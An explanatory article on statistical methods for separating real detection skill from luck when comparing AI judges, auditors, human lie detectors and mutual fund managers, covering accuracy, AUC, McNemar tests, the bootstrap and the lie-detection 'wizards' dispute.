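# Telling detection skill from luck when AI evaluators and auditors are compared

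## What detection skill is, and how chance can look like it

Detection skill is the ability to tell faulty things from sound ones, such as a lie from a true statement, a scan with a tumour from a clear one, or a language model with a hidden defect from one without. Researchers measure it by giving several evaluators the same test and ranking them by how many items each gets right. An evaluator is any person or system that judges items and can be right or wrong. In AI work, it is often a judge, which is a language model that grades or compares outputs, or an auditor, which is a person or AI agent that searches a system or dataset for faults nobody has pointed out in advance.

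Every ranking of evaluators puts someone first, even if no evaluator is better than the rest. The test items may happen to suit one of them, and an evaluator that is unsure will sometimes guess correctly. Statistical methods help show how large a lead has to be, and on how many items, before luck stops being a plausible explanation.

Two 2026 state laws give the question practical importance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers of frontier models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California's AB 1405 (enacted text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) sets up a public register of AI auditors by 2029. Both laws concern compliance audits, and neither requires a test of whether one auditor finds more than another. Illinois requires "demonstrated competence", and California requires a description of the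 basis for any accuracy claim.

### The table of verdicts

The methods all start from the same kind of table, with a row for each item and a column for each evaluator. An item is one unit of the test, such as a statement, a scan, an answer or sometimes a whole target model. Each cell shows whether the evaluator's verdict on that item matched the ground truth, which is the answer the test counts as correct.

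| Item | Ground truth | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | faulty | right | right | right |
| 2 | faulty | right | wrong | right |
| 3 | sound | right | right | wrong |
| 4 | faulty | wrong | wrong | right |
| 5 | sound | right | wrong | wrong |

The share of correct cells in a column is the evaluator's accuracy, which is 80% for A, 40% for B and 60% for C. C flagged every item as faulty, and 60% of them were, so it would have got the same score without looking at any of them.

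The hit rate is the share of faulty items that an evaluator flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it wrongly flags. C flags every item, so both of its rates are 100%. An evaluator that cannot tell faulty items from sound ones will have equal rates in the long run, however often it flags items, so the gap between the two rates indicates skill.

The mix of faulty and sound items affects how misleading accuracy is. On a test with 90 faulty items and 10 sound ones, a careful evaluator with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% correctly judges 72 faulty and 9 sound items, for an accuracy of 81%. An evaluator that flags everything scores 90%. If 10 items are faulty and 90 are sound, the careful evaluator scores 89%, while one that flags nothing scores 90%.

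Many evaluators return a suspicion score, such as a probability or a mark out of ten, instead of a yes or no. Someone then has to choose a cut-off for flagging, and lowering it to catch more faults also tends to raise more false alarms. The AUC, or "area under the curve", avoids that choice. It is the chance that a randomly picked faulty item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly picked sound one, with ties counting half. The curve plots hit rate against false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. Suppose two faulty items score 0.9 and 0.6, and three sound ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The faulty item scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing averages 0.5. The evaluator that flags everything ties every pair and gets 0.5 whatever the mix of items, while the careful one gets 0.85. Because the AUC ignores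 the cut-off actually used, an evaluator with an AUC of 0.95 can still miss most faults if its operator sets the cut-off too high.

### Skill and luck

An accuracy of 80% on 100 items describes those 100 items. Skill is the score an evaluator would get over all items of the kind tested, most of which no test contains. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, made this precise for tests of language models by treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger unseen pool, and his arithmetic carries over to evaluators of any kind. Write the score on item i as

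s_i = x_i + e_i

where x_i is the average the evaluator would get if it met that item over and over, and e_i is whatever this particular answer adds or takes away. Skill is the average of x over the whole pool. Luck is the distance between that and the observed average over n items, and its variance (the average squared distance) is

(variance of x across items + average variance of e) / n

The variance of x contributes because the test contains only some of the possible items. The variance of e comes from randomness in the evaluator's answers. Adding items reduces both contributions, but repeating the same items reduces only the contribution from e.

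Miller works an example with right-or-wrong scores and difficulties spread evenly from impossible to trivial. The variance of x is then 1/12 and the average answer noise is 1/6, so two-thirds of the luck comes from the evaluator's own inconsistency. Asking every question twice and averaging the scores removes a third of the total variance, asking four times removes half, and no number of repeats removes more than two-thirds. Real evaluators may be much more consistent. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, run-to-run noise on right-or-wrong items is usually minimal because most models answer such items the same way each time. The chapter adds sources of instability that Miller's two terms do not separate, including prompt wording and disagreement between the people or judges who do the scoring. Its opening example is a ranking of ten language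 models in which the top two trade places overnight, though the models have not changed.

Miller advises against removing answer noise by setting a language model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is, and at zero the model gives its most likely answer every time. In a true-or-false version of Miller's example, an item the model used to get right 60% of the time becomes a certain success and one at 40% a certain failure, so the variance across items triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. Single answers at the old setting had the same total variance, but repeating the questions could reduce it, which no longer works at zero.

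The standard error is the square root of the variance of luck, and it gives the typical distance between an observed score and the skill it estimates. For right-or-wrong items, it can be estimated as √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the observed share right and n is the number of items. An evaluator who gets 80 of 100 items right has a standard error of 4.0 percentage points, and one who gets 21 of 30 right has a standard error of 8.4 points. A band of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score (a 95% confidence interval) will contain the true skill in about 95 tests out of 100, if the test has enough items for the normal curve to be a fair approximation.

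### The best of many

The interval for the auditor with 21 out of 30 runs from 54% to 86%, which excludes the 50% expected from guessing. A more precise comparison uses a null model, which describes explicitly how scores would be distributed if the evaluators had no skill, or did not differ in it. The simplest null model here is a fair coin flip for each item. Coin flips would get 15 of 30 right on average, and the probability of getting 21 or more right, found by adding the binomial probabilities from 21 to 30, is 0.021. This is a p-value, the probability under the null model of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Most researchers treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence against the null model.

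They would be entitled to do so if they had picked this auditor before the test. Suppose instead that 40 auditors took it and this one came first. If all 40 guess independently by flipping coins, each scores below 21 with probability 0.979, and all of them do with probability 0.979^40, or about 0.42. The chance that at least one reaches 21 is therefore 58%, so a top score of 21 is about what guessing alone would produce. Even a top score of 23 or more would occur in about 10% of such groups, and the winner would need at least 24 for that probability to fall below 5%.

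The auditor gives the same answers in both stories but comes to our attention in different ways, so the number of entrants is part of the evidence, and the part most easily lost. A research team that tries 40 prompts for an AI judge and writes up only the best one has run the same kind of contest, and a reader who sees only the winner cannot correct for the other 39. The simplest remedy is a second test on fresh items, where an auditor that scored 21 by guessing at random should be expected to score 15.

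### Two evaluators on the same items

Comparing evaluators with one another, rather than with a coin, brings in the fact that they judged the same items. Suppose A and B each judge 100 items, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 62 | 18 |
| **A wrong** | 8 | 12 |

A scores 80 and B scores 70. If they had taken separate tests, the luck in their scores would be independent and the two variances would add, so the difference would have a standard error of √(4.0² + 4.6²), or 6.1 points. A's 10-point lead would then be 1.64 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.10.

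But A and B were tested on the same 100 items, so an item that both miss lowers both scores without changing the gap between them. A paired comparison therefore scores each item by the difference between the two evaluators: +1 for the 18 items that only A got right, −1 for the 8 that only B got right, and 0 for the remaining 74. The average difference is 0.10 and its variance is 0.26 − 0.10² = 0.25, so the standard error is √(0.25/100), or 5.0 points.

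Testing two evaluators on the same items reduces the standard error of their difference more when they tend to find the same items hard. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular tests. The correlation for A and B is 0.33, near the bottom of that range. If it were 0.7, the standard error would be 3.4 points, and the same 10-point lead would be hard to dismiss as luck.

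A more direct method for right-or-wrong verdicts was introduced by the psychologist Quinn McNemar in 1947. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, sets out its exact form. The method drops the items that both evaluators got right or both got wrong, since these carry no information about who is better, and checks whether fair coin flips could plausibly produce the split among the rest. Here 26 items remain, split 18 to 8 in A's favor. The chance of 18 or more heads in 26 flips is 0.038. Doubling it, because B could just as well have been ahead, gives p = 0.076. The common shortcut uses a normal curve instead of exact coin-flip probabilities. It gives (18 − 8)/√26 = 1.96, or p = 0.05, which is at the conventional threshold for significance, while the exact result misses it.

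For 18 heads in 26 flips, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.076, while the shortcut of using a smooth curve gives about 0.05. The number of heads is always a whole number, so its distribution is a row of bars. The exact test counts all of the bar at 18, which has a probability of 0.023, but a smooth curve cut off at 18 includes only about half of it. Losing half a bar at each end of the distribution lowers the p-value by about 0.023, which is nearly all of the difference. Starting the curve at 17.5 instead, which is called a continuity correction, raises the shortcut's p-value to 0.078.

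The exact figure is not necessarily the better one. With 26 disagreements, the exact p-value jumps from 0.076 for a split of 18 to 8 down to 0.029 for 19 to 7, with no possible value in between. A researcher who insists on a value below 0.05 is in practice accepting a false-positive risk of only 2.9%, and will therefore miss some real differences. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, call exact methods overly conservative and note that normal approximations frequently exceed their stated error rate. They favour a compromise, the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of metrics for medical AI, also describes this test as the frequent choice for small and moderate samples. For A and B it gives 0.052. Whether the figure is 0.05, 0.052 or 0.076, A's lead is suggestive, but 100 items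 are too few to settle whether A is better.

The number of test items needed depends mostly on how often the two systems disagree. *PolyRoute* (2026), which introduces a benchmark in twelve languages, gives a rule of thumb for the smallest true difference that a paired test will detect 80% of the time. That difference is a constant times √(d/n), where d is the share of items on which the two systems differ and n is the number of items. The constant is 3.42 for p below 0.01 and works out to 2.80 for p below 0.05. With d at 0.26, a test of 100 items can reliably detect a gap of about 14 points at the 5% level, and detecting a true 10-point gap takes about 200 items. *PolyRoute* has only about 26 test items per language. With that few, two systems that differ on a quarter of the items need a gap of 34 points at the 1% level, so *PolyRoute* does not rank systems by language.

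Published leaderboards often consist of pairs like A and B. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), thirteen language models answered the same 413 legal research questions. The top two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, passed 42.9% and 40.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 52 questions that GPT-5.5 failed, and GPT-5.5 passed 39 that Claude Opus 4.8 failed, which gives a p-value of 0.17. Two of the twelve pairs of neighbours in the ranking differed significantly at the 5% level, and the paper concludes that the leaderboard supports tiers but not a strict order.

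Even two clear gaps may be too many, because the more tests are run, the likelier it is that some will give a low p-value by chance. The Holm correction, a standard way to allow for this, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. With twelve tests, it raises the two low values in the legal benchmark from 0.001 and 0.006 to about 0.012 and 0.066, which leaves only the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6, in third place, and GLM-5.2, in fourth. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) reports a similar change. On 546 shared items, Gemini alone was right on 17 and Grok alone on 6, for a p-value of 0.035, which rose to 0.104 after correction for four comparisons. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends the paired calculation from two models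 to any number and likewise advises that claims about ranks should both pair results by question and correct for multiple comparisons.

### The bootstrap

McNemar's test works because a right-or-wrong verdict reduces to a coin flip. A difference between two AUCs does not, and neither does the gap between first place and fifth. The bootstrap handles these cases by brute force. Its premise is that the items at hand are the best available picture of the pool they came from, so that drawing new tests out of them imitates drawing new tests out of the pool. On the table of A and B it goes like this:

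1. Draw 100 items at random from the 100, putting each one back before the next draw. Some items will come up two or three times, and about 37 will not come up at all.
2. For every item drawn, copy its whole row, A's verdict together with B's.
3. Work out both scores on this new set, and the difference between them.
4. Do it all again several thousand times, and look at how the differences spread.

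The differences centre on 10 points with a standard deviation of 5.0, the same as the earlier paired standard error. The middle 95% run from about 0 to 20, and B ties or beats A in about 3% of the redraws.

Step 2 keeps each row intact because redrawing A's and B's columns separately would treat the two as if they had taken different tests, and the spread would grow to 6.1 points. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which compares language models separated by a point or less, uses the paired form for this reason. It draws the items once and rescores both systems on the same draw.

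The 3% comes from redraws of data in which A leads, so it is not a p-value. The redraws centre on A's lead and show how much it might vary, whereas a p-value needs a null model in which there is no lead. Resampling can also produce a p-value. If A and B are equally good, their names are interchangeable within each row, so one can swap them at random in each row, repeat this thousands of times, and count how often the gap reaches 10 points in either direction. On right-or-wrong data, the share of repetitions that reach it converges on the exact McNemar p-value, 0.076.

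Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for plain averages over many questions, where the ordinary standard error is enough. The example supports this, since both methods give 5.0 points. He makes an exception for complicated scores and sampling schemes. AUCs on small tests are arguably such a case, and mutual fund researchers have gone further and bootstrapped a whole ranking at once.

The bootstrap doesn't assume that errors follow a normal curve, but it still assumes that the items are independent draws. If ten questions concern the same passage of text, redrawing them one by one makes the test look more informative than it is. Redrawing whole passages accounts for this, as do clustered standard errors, which use a formula instead. The bootstrap also doesn't by itself correct for picking the best performer out of several. In the Bangla comparison, the bootstrap interval for Gemini's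 lead over Grok excluded zero (0.4 to 3.9 points), while the corrected McNemar test found no significant difference. The paper attributes the conflict to the bootstrap interval not being corrected for multiple comparisons.

### Shared mistakes and the effective sample size

Questions about one passage are an instance of a wider problem, which is that correlated observations count for less than their number. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information. Take m observations with the same variance v, and let r be the average correlation between pairs of them. The variance of their mean is v(1 + (m − 1)r)/m. The mean of k independent observations has variance v/k. Setting the two equal gives

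k = m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

This equals m when r is 0 and a single observation when r is 1. Miller describes the same two extremes for questions within a group, and calls the clustered standard error a "sliding scale" between them.

The formula applies to evaluators as well as to items. Suppose five AI judges vote on whether an answer is faulty, and their errors correlate at 0.5. Together they count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7 independent votes. Adding similar judges hardly helps, since a hundred would count as 1.98 votes and no number of them can exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

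Error correlation is the tendency of two evaluators to be wrong on the same items. It makes a comparison between them more precise, because shared difficulty cancels out of the difference in their scores, but it weakens a panel made up of both, because the second vote largely repeats the first.

It also changes the best-of-many calculation. When 40 auditors each flip their own coin, at least one scores 21 or better in 58% of tests. If all 40 copied their verdicts from the same coin, that chance would fall to 2.1%, the same as for a single auditor, but whenever it happened, all 40 would reach 21 together. Anyone who treated their scores as independent would then mistake a single run of luck for overwhelming evidence of skill.

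## The lie-detection "wizards", 29 high scorers among 12,000 people

The psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman ran a similar contest with people instead of AI auditors. They screened more than 12,000 professionals, including police officers and psychotherapists, for the ability to tell from a video whether someone was lying. In 2004 they named 29 of them "wizards", people with a rare and real talent for detecting lies. Other psychologists answered that luck could produce 29 such scores among 12,000 people, and the two sides argued in journals for several years.

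The screening used three video tests, each with ten clips of people who were lying or telling the truth. The speakers talked about their opinions in one test, a theft in another and their feelings in the third. To count as a wizard, a professional had to judge at least 9 clips correctly on the opinion test, and then at least 8 on either the theft test or the feelings test.

### How many wizards luck would produce

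In 2007 Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal worked out how many people would meet this rule if nobody had any special talent. Let x be the chance of getting at least 9 on the opinion test, y the chance of at least 8 on the crime test, and z the chance of at least 8 on the emotion test. The chance of passing one or both of the later tests is y + z − yz, where subtracting yz avoids counting twice the people who pass both. The chance of qualifying is therefore

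x(y + z − yz)

and multiplying by 12,000 gives the expected number of lucky wizards.

Suppose everyone flips a coin for each clip. Ten flips have 1,024 equally likely outcomes. One gets every clip right and ten get nine right, so x, the chance of at least nine correct answers, is 11/1,024, or 0.0107. Another 45 get eight right, so y and z, the chances of at least eight correct answers, are each 56/1,024, or 0.0547. The chance of qualifying is then 0.00114, or about one person in 875. Bond and Uysal calculated that about 15 people would be expected to qualify by luck, but exact binomial values give 13.7.

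Their second null model used the accuracy students had shown in earlier research instead of a coin flip, which raised the expected number to about 70. Students did only slightly better than a coin, but a candidate needs two high scores, so a small rise in accuracy multiplies the number who qualify. The table shows this for a few accuracies, assuming everyone has the same chance of being right on every clip.

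| Accuracy of every candidate | Pass the opinion test | Of those, pass at least one more | Expected wizards in 12,000 | Expected to pass all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1% | 10.6% | 13.7 | 0.4 |
| 54% | 2.0% | 17.0% | 41 | 1.9 |
| 56% | 2.7% | 21.0% | 68 | 4.0 |
| 60% | 4.6% | 30.7% | 171 | 15.6 |

An accuracy of about 56% gives Bond and Uysal's figure of 70. The 54% row matches the average accuracy that Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, found across more than 24,000 people in earlier experiments.

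Random guessing does not explain the 29 wizards well. It would produce 13.7 on average, and 29 or more in only about one of every 5,000 screenings. The case that the wizards were merely lucky therefore rests on the student model, in which everyone is equally accurate and slightly better than chance. That model is more realistic, given the average accuracy of 54%, and it predicts more wizards than O'Sullivan and Ekman found.

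In Paul Ekman Group's *Wizards of Lie Detection*, Ekman recalls showing the clips to tens of thousands of people, of whom only about 5% did better than chance. He does not say there what score counted as better than chance. If it was 8 out of 10, 5.5% of people would have reached it by flipping a coin for each answer.

### The number who took all three tests

The calculation assumes that all 12,000 professionals were ready to take every test. But O'Sullivan and Ekman invited people to take the crime and emotion tests based on their opinion score, and how many accepted is unknown. Each person who declined or was never invited lowers the number of wizards expected by luck. Under the student model, that number drops from 70 to 29 if only about 5,000 of the 12,000 would have continued after qualifying. Bond and Uysal also ran the calculation using the higher accuracy of all the people tested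 in earlier research, and the expected number was then 29 with only 2,248 people.

The opinion scores were also self-reported, which has the opposite effect. When everyone is guessing, about four times as many people get 8 right as get 9 or 10, so even slightly generous marking can add a meaningful number of high scorers. If one in ten of the people with 8 claimed a 9, the expected number of lucky wizards under coin flipping would rise from 14 to 19.

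These two gaps in the protocol make the total of 29 hard to interpret, because the number of wizards expected from luck alone can be above or below it, depending on how many people we assume took the tests. But the share of lucky wizards expected to pass all three tests is the same whether 2,000 or 12,000 people took them. That share is small, at 3% if everyone flips coins, 6% if everyone is 56% accurate and 9% if everyone is 60% accurate.

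Newspaper reports from the time suggest that the real share was about half. O'Sullivan told a briefing covered by the Los Angeles Times (2004) that she had found 14 "ultimate experts", who could spot lies about feelings as well as lies about a crime, and 13 others who were good at particular types of lie. The Vindicator's *Test of Truth* also reports that 14 people did well on all three tests, and that 17 did well on two. Equally able people would produce such a split if each had roughly a two-in-three chance of scoring 8 or more on each later test, which requires an accuracy of nearly 80%.

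So luck looks like a good explanation for the people who passed only one of the later tests, but a poor one for the 14 who passed both. This inference deserves limited weight because it relies on counts in newspapers rather than the raw scores. Factors other than skill, such as having already seen the clips in a training course, could also help someone do well on every test.

### Real spread and chance spread

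A count of wizards uses only the very top of the ranking. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo looked at everyone's scores instead. In 2008 they pooled 247 samples of people judging lies and estimated how much of the spread within those samples reflected real differences in ability. Their starting point was that

observed variance = variance of ability + error variance

The left-hand side is calculated directly from the scores. If one can also calculate the error variance, subtracting it gives the variance of ability, even though nobody's true ability can be observed.

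If everyone in a group has a true accuracy of exactly 54% and judges 20 clips, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.54 × 0.46/20), or 11.1 percentage points. About one person in nine would score 70% or more. Chance alone would therefore account for an observed standard deviation of 11.1 points. If the observed figure were 13 points, the part due to ability would be √(13² − 11.1²), or about 6.7 points.

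After this correction, Bond and DePaulo estimated the spread in ability at less than one percentage point. They also concluded that the best scores were no higher than a random process would be expected to produce, according to an editor's note in *Is Le Mot Juste?* (O'Sullivan, 2013). People did differ reliably in how ready they were to believe a speaker. A more trusting person accepts more truths but catches fewer lies, and is no better at telling the two apart.

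A spread below one point allows for some wizards but limits their number. Suppose one person in 1,300 has an accuracy of 90% and everyone else has 54%. The spread in ability is then about one point. If all 29 wizards had 90% accuracy, they would be about one in 400 of those screened, and the spread would be 1.8 points. If Bond and DePaulo's result also holds for police officers and therapists, it is therefore hard to reconcile with 29 true wizards in 12,000 but quite compatible with three or four.

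### Clips of unequal difficulty

The error variance in the example is calculated as if every clip were equally difficult. Real clips vary in difficulty because some people lie badly and some truthful people look dishonest. Bond and DePaulo themselves found that speakers differ reliably in how credible they seem, whether or not they are lying.

To see why this matters, imagine a test in which half the clips are so obvious that everyone gets them right and the other half so misleading that everyone gets them wrong. Everyone scores 50%, and there is no chance spread at all. In general, if p_j is the chance of a correct verdict on clip j, and everyone sees the same n clips, the error variance is

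(p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p_j)) / n

where p̄ is the average of the p_j and Var(p_j) is their variance across clips. Unequal difficulty thus lowers the error variance by Var(p_j)/n. If the difficulties in the 20-clip test have a standard deviation of 0.2, the chance spread is √((0.2484 − 0.04)/20), or 10.2 points instead of 11.1.

This small difference can hide real variation in ability. A researcher who observes a spread of 11.1 points and assumes the clips are equally difficult will conclude that ability does not vary. With the difficulties just described, the spread in ability is actually √(11.1² − 10.2²), or about 4.5 points. The effect on any published estimate depends on how its correction treated differences between clips.

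The student model gives every clip in a test the same chance of a correct verdict, so it may predict too many lucky high scores. Suppose five clips in each test have a 76% chance of a correct verdict and the other five have a 36% chance. The average is still 56%, and the standard deviation across clips is 0.2. A score of 9 now requires at least four correct verdicts on clips that people usually misjudge, and the expected number of wizards among 12,000 people falls from 68 to 36. The coin-flip model's prediction doesn't change, because a coin has a 50% chance of being right on every clip.

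This is an inference from the formula, and we would need the actual difficulties of the 30 clips to know how much it matters. With the invented difficulties used here, luck still accounts for all 29 wizards if everyone went on to take the later tests, but it allows for far fewer dropouts than Bond and Uysal's figure of 70 suggests.

### O'Sullivan's replies

O'Sullivan answered Bond and Uysal in 2007 and Bond and DePaulo in 2008. She objected mainly to the experiments behind the averages. Most participants were college students with little experience of catching liars and little reason to try, and most of the lies were trivial. Ekman had long argued that someone with nothing at stake shows few signs of strain, so an observer has little to detect.

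This is a serious point, because a test can't reveal differences in ability if its clips contain no clues. Wizards and beginners would both have to guess, and the corrected spread would be close to zero however much they differ elsewhere. In *Lie defectives*, a Science News article about the 2008 dispute, O'Sullivan maintained that people differ significantly in accuracy "if you pick your subjects appropriately".

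Higher stakes do not reliably make people better at detecting lies, though. *The truth about lies* (2010), a review of research on high-stakes deception, describes an experiment in which Aldert Vrij and Samantha Mann showed police officers clips of people making emotional public pleas, some of them false. The stakes were high for the speakers and the officers had professional experience, yet the officers did no better than chance. The review presents this as the usual result, but it also includes several studies in which particular professional groups beat chance.

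O'Sullivan relied heavily on those professional groups. They are evidence that some training or experience helps, or that people who are good at spotting lies tend to choose certain jobs. They are weaker evidence for wizards, since a whole group can average 60% without anyone in it being exceptional. Bond also disputed the evidence, accusing the researchers of incompetence in one of their publications on lie detection and of suppressing data in another. They replied in *Scoring and reporting* that his claims rested on a "tortured re-interpretation" of an old manuscript, which he had cited without permission.

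A better argument for individual skill comes from the kinds of lies that wizards caught. O'Sullivan's 2013 chapter, by which time the project had 50 experts, gives average scores for 18 police professionals and 10 therapists or psychologists among them:

| | Opinion | Crime | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 88% | 88% | 69% |
| Therapists and psychologists | 89% | 61% | 82% |

High averages mean little, because O'Sullivan chose these people for their high scores. She required each of them to do well on at least two tests, so a weak result on one usually comes with a strong result on another. But if they had been selected by luck, about as many officers should have passed the emotion test as the crime test, and likewise for the therapists. Instead, the police did well on the crime test and the therapists on the emotion test, as one would expect if they had learned from their work. The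 27-point gap between the two groups on the crime test is about five standard errors. A modest advantage shared by all police officers would shift the results in the same direction, though probably not this far.

O'Sullivan also reports that the project found no experts among college students, "although thousands have been examined". She offers this as a sign that expertise is concentrated in certain groups, but it would also count against the luck hypothesis if many of the students had taken all three tests. The chapter's criterion is a score of 80% or more on at least two of the three, which is easier to meet than the 2004 rule. If 2,000 students had taken all three tests by flipping coins, about 17 should have met it, and finding none would be extraordinary. Most likely, few students took more than one test, in which case the lack of experts among them is little evidence for or against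 either hypothesis. Both sides therefore needed to know how many people had completed all three tests.

Therese Pigott and Meng-Jia Wu continued the statistical side of the argument in *Psychological Bulletin* with a comment, *Methodological issues in meta-analyzing standard deviations* (2008). Bond and DePaulo replied to them and to O'Sullivan in *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008).

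### Testing the high scorers again

O'Sullivan's remaining defence was that her wizards had performed well more than once. Repeated success is the right kind of evidence, but the later tests were used to choose the wizards, so Bond and Uysal's calculation already accounts for them. A cleaner check is to fix the list of high scorers first and then test them on clips they have not seen.

How far their scores should fall depends on how much of the original spread was real. If ability follows a roughly normal curve, the expected score on the new test is

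group average + (variance of ability / observed variance) × (first score − group average)

Suppose someone scores 80% on 20 clips in a group that averages 54%. If the spread in ability is 1 point and the chance spread is 11.1 points, the fraction in brackets is 0.008 and the person's expected score on fresh clips is 54.2%. If the spreads are 4.5 and 10.2 points, the fraction is 0.16 and the expected score is 58%. In both cases, most of the person's lead should disappear.

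Gary Bond, a different psychologist from Charles Bond, published a retest of this kind in 2008. He recorded paroled felons making true and false statements and showed the videos to students and law enforcement personnel. Two people stood out, both Native American women who worked as correctional officers for the Bureau of Indian Affairs. They scored over 80% in a first round of tests and 90% in a second. A signal detection analysis, which measures discrimination separately from bias, found that they distinguished lies from truths well and did not favor either answer. Eye tracking suggested that they decided quickly, using nonverbal cues.

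Both women improved on the second round, whereas their scores would have been expected to fall towards the average if their first results had been luck. The strength of this evidence depends on the length of the retest and the number of people who took it. A person flipping coins gets at least 9 of 10 fresh clips right about once in 93 attempts, and at least 18 of 20 about once in 5,000. If 50 lucky high scorers take a ten-clip retest, there is a 42% chance that at least one of them scores 9 or more.

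Even a flawless retest could show only that these two officers had a real ability to read the felons in the videos. They might not do as well with a friend who is lying about feelings, and the lower scores of O'Sullivan's police experts on the emotion test give some reason to doubt that they would. Two successful retests also would not establish that the 29 wizards were genuine, because the wizards were different people who had qualified on different tests. Bond and DePaulo's estimate leaves room for rare exceptions, so two experts are too few to contradict it.

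Later research has looked for stable differences among ordinary people, with mixed results. In *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009), university students watched clips in two sessions a week apart and found every type of lie hard to detect. Students who did relatively well in one session also did so in the other when the speakers were children answering yes-or-no questions about a misdeed, but scores in the two sessions showed no significant correlation when the speakers were adults giving true or invented accounts. Further experiments ruled out the speakers' age, the interview style and the naturalness of the situation as explanations, so the reason for the difference remains unclear.

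The lack of a correlation for adults is weaker evidence against stable ability than it may seem. If ability had a spread of 4.5 points and each session had 20 clips, the expected correlation between sessions would be only 0.16, the same as the fraction in the earlier example. An experiment needs about 300 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small at the 5% level.

Lie detection may also not be a single ability that such tests can measure. O'Sullivan's chapter cites Gemma Warren's finding that people who were better at noticing subtle facial expressions were better at catching emotional lies but not other lies. Stewart, Wright and Atherton, in *Deception Detection and Truth Detection Are Dependent on Different Cognitive and Emotional Traits*, argue that recognising lies and recognising true statements draw on different traits. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026),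 in *I Told You So!*, similarly found that people's beliefs about verbal cues were related to how well they recognised truths but not how well they recognised lies. A score out of ten combines both kinds of success, so someone who is consistently good at catching liars could still get an unremarkable total by doubting too many honest speakers.

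## Mutual fund managers and the bootstrap of a whole ranking

The argument over the wizards was hard to settle because nobody knew how many people had taken all three tests. Mutual funds, which pool investors' money and pay a manager to choose stocks, have much fuller records. Databases hold the monthly returns of nearly every American stock fund, including those that later closed, so economists know how many managers there were and how each one performed.

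Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2005), in *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?*, used these records to ask whether the best managers are good at picking stocks or just the luckiest of a large group. Their main test covers 1,788 funds with at least five years of returns between 1975 and 2002. They used the bootstrap to build a null model from the funds' own returns. A coin flip would not work as the null model, because a monthly return is not simply right or wrong and some funds take much bigger risks than others.

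### Alpha and its t-statistic

A manager can earn high returns without any skill by holding a kind of stock that happens to do well. Alpha is the part of a fund's average return that remains after allowing for this. It comes from a regression, which finds the mix of broad market movements that best matches the fund:

r_t = α + b·M_t + s·S_t + h·V_t + p·W_t + e_t

Here r_t is the fund's return in month t and M_t is the return of the whole stock market, both minus the return on Treasury bills. S_t is the return of small companies minus that of large ones. V_t is the return of companies that are cheap relative to their book value minus that of expensive ones. W_t is the return of the past year's winners minus that of its losers. The coefficients b, s, h and p show how strongly the fund moves with each of these factors, and the residual e_t is the part of that month's return that the regression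 doesn't explain. A fund with an alpha of zero has done as well as a passive portfolio with the same exposures.

Alpha is an average over months, just as accuracy is an average over items, so it also has a standard error. Dividing alpha by its standard error gives the t-statistic. A fund with an alpha of 0.5% a month and a standard error of 0.25% has a t-statistic of 2, and so does a fund with an alpha of 0.1% and a standard error of 0.05%.

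### Simulating funds without skill

The basic procedure goes like this:

1. Fit the regression to each fund's returns, and save its coefficients and its residuals.
2. For each fund, draw residuals at random with replacement until there are as many as the fund has months.
3. Add the drawn residuals to the part of the fund's return that the factors explain, and leave alpha out. The result is an artificial history of the same fund with a true alpha of exactly zero.
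4. Fit the regression to the artificial history. The new estimate of alpha will usually differ from zero, because the draw may contain more good months than bad ones, and the whole of the difference is luck.
5. When every fund has a new estimate, sort the estimates from highest to lowest and record the value at each rank.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a thousand times.

Each rank has its own distribution of alphas under the null model, which can be compared with the alpha of the real fund at that rank. For example, the fifth-best real fund had an alpha of 1.3% a month. The fifth-best artificial fund did at least as well in 2% of the simulations, so the p-value for that rank is 0.02. Different funds come fifth in different simulations, so this p-value accounts for the search through 1,788 candidates. The second-best real fund had a larger alpha than the fifth-best but was not significant, because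 the second-best artificial fund often had a very large alpha by luck alone.

Kosowski and colleagues found that luck alone should put nine funds above an alpha of 10% a year after costs, but 29 funds exceeded that level. They also found 128 funds with an alpha below −6%, when luck would account for 63. The evidence of skill came mainly from growth funds, while the best income funds appeared to have been merely lucky. The evidence was stronger before 1990 than afterwards.

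If each fund's luck is independent of the others', the number of funds that exceed 10% by luck has a standard deviation of at most √9, or 3. A count of 29 would then be more than six standard deviations above what luck predicts, and the paper calls the evidence for skill overwhelming. That conclusion depends on the independence assumption, which later became the main point of dispute.

### Why a normal curve misjudges the ranking

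The bootstrap takes more work than looking up a t-statistic in a table, but one reason to use it is that the luck in many funds' returns doesn't follow a normal distribution. Managers often hold large positions in a few stocks or industries, so a single event can produce an extreme month. Kosowski and colleagues rejected a normal distribution for 48% of the funds, often most strongly for those with very high or very low alphas.

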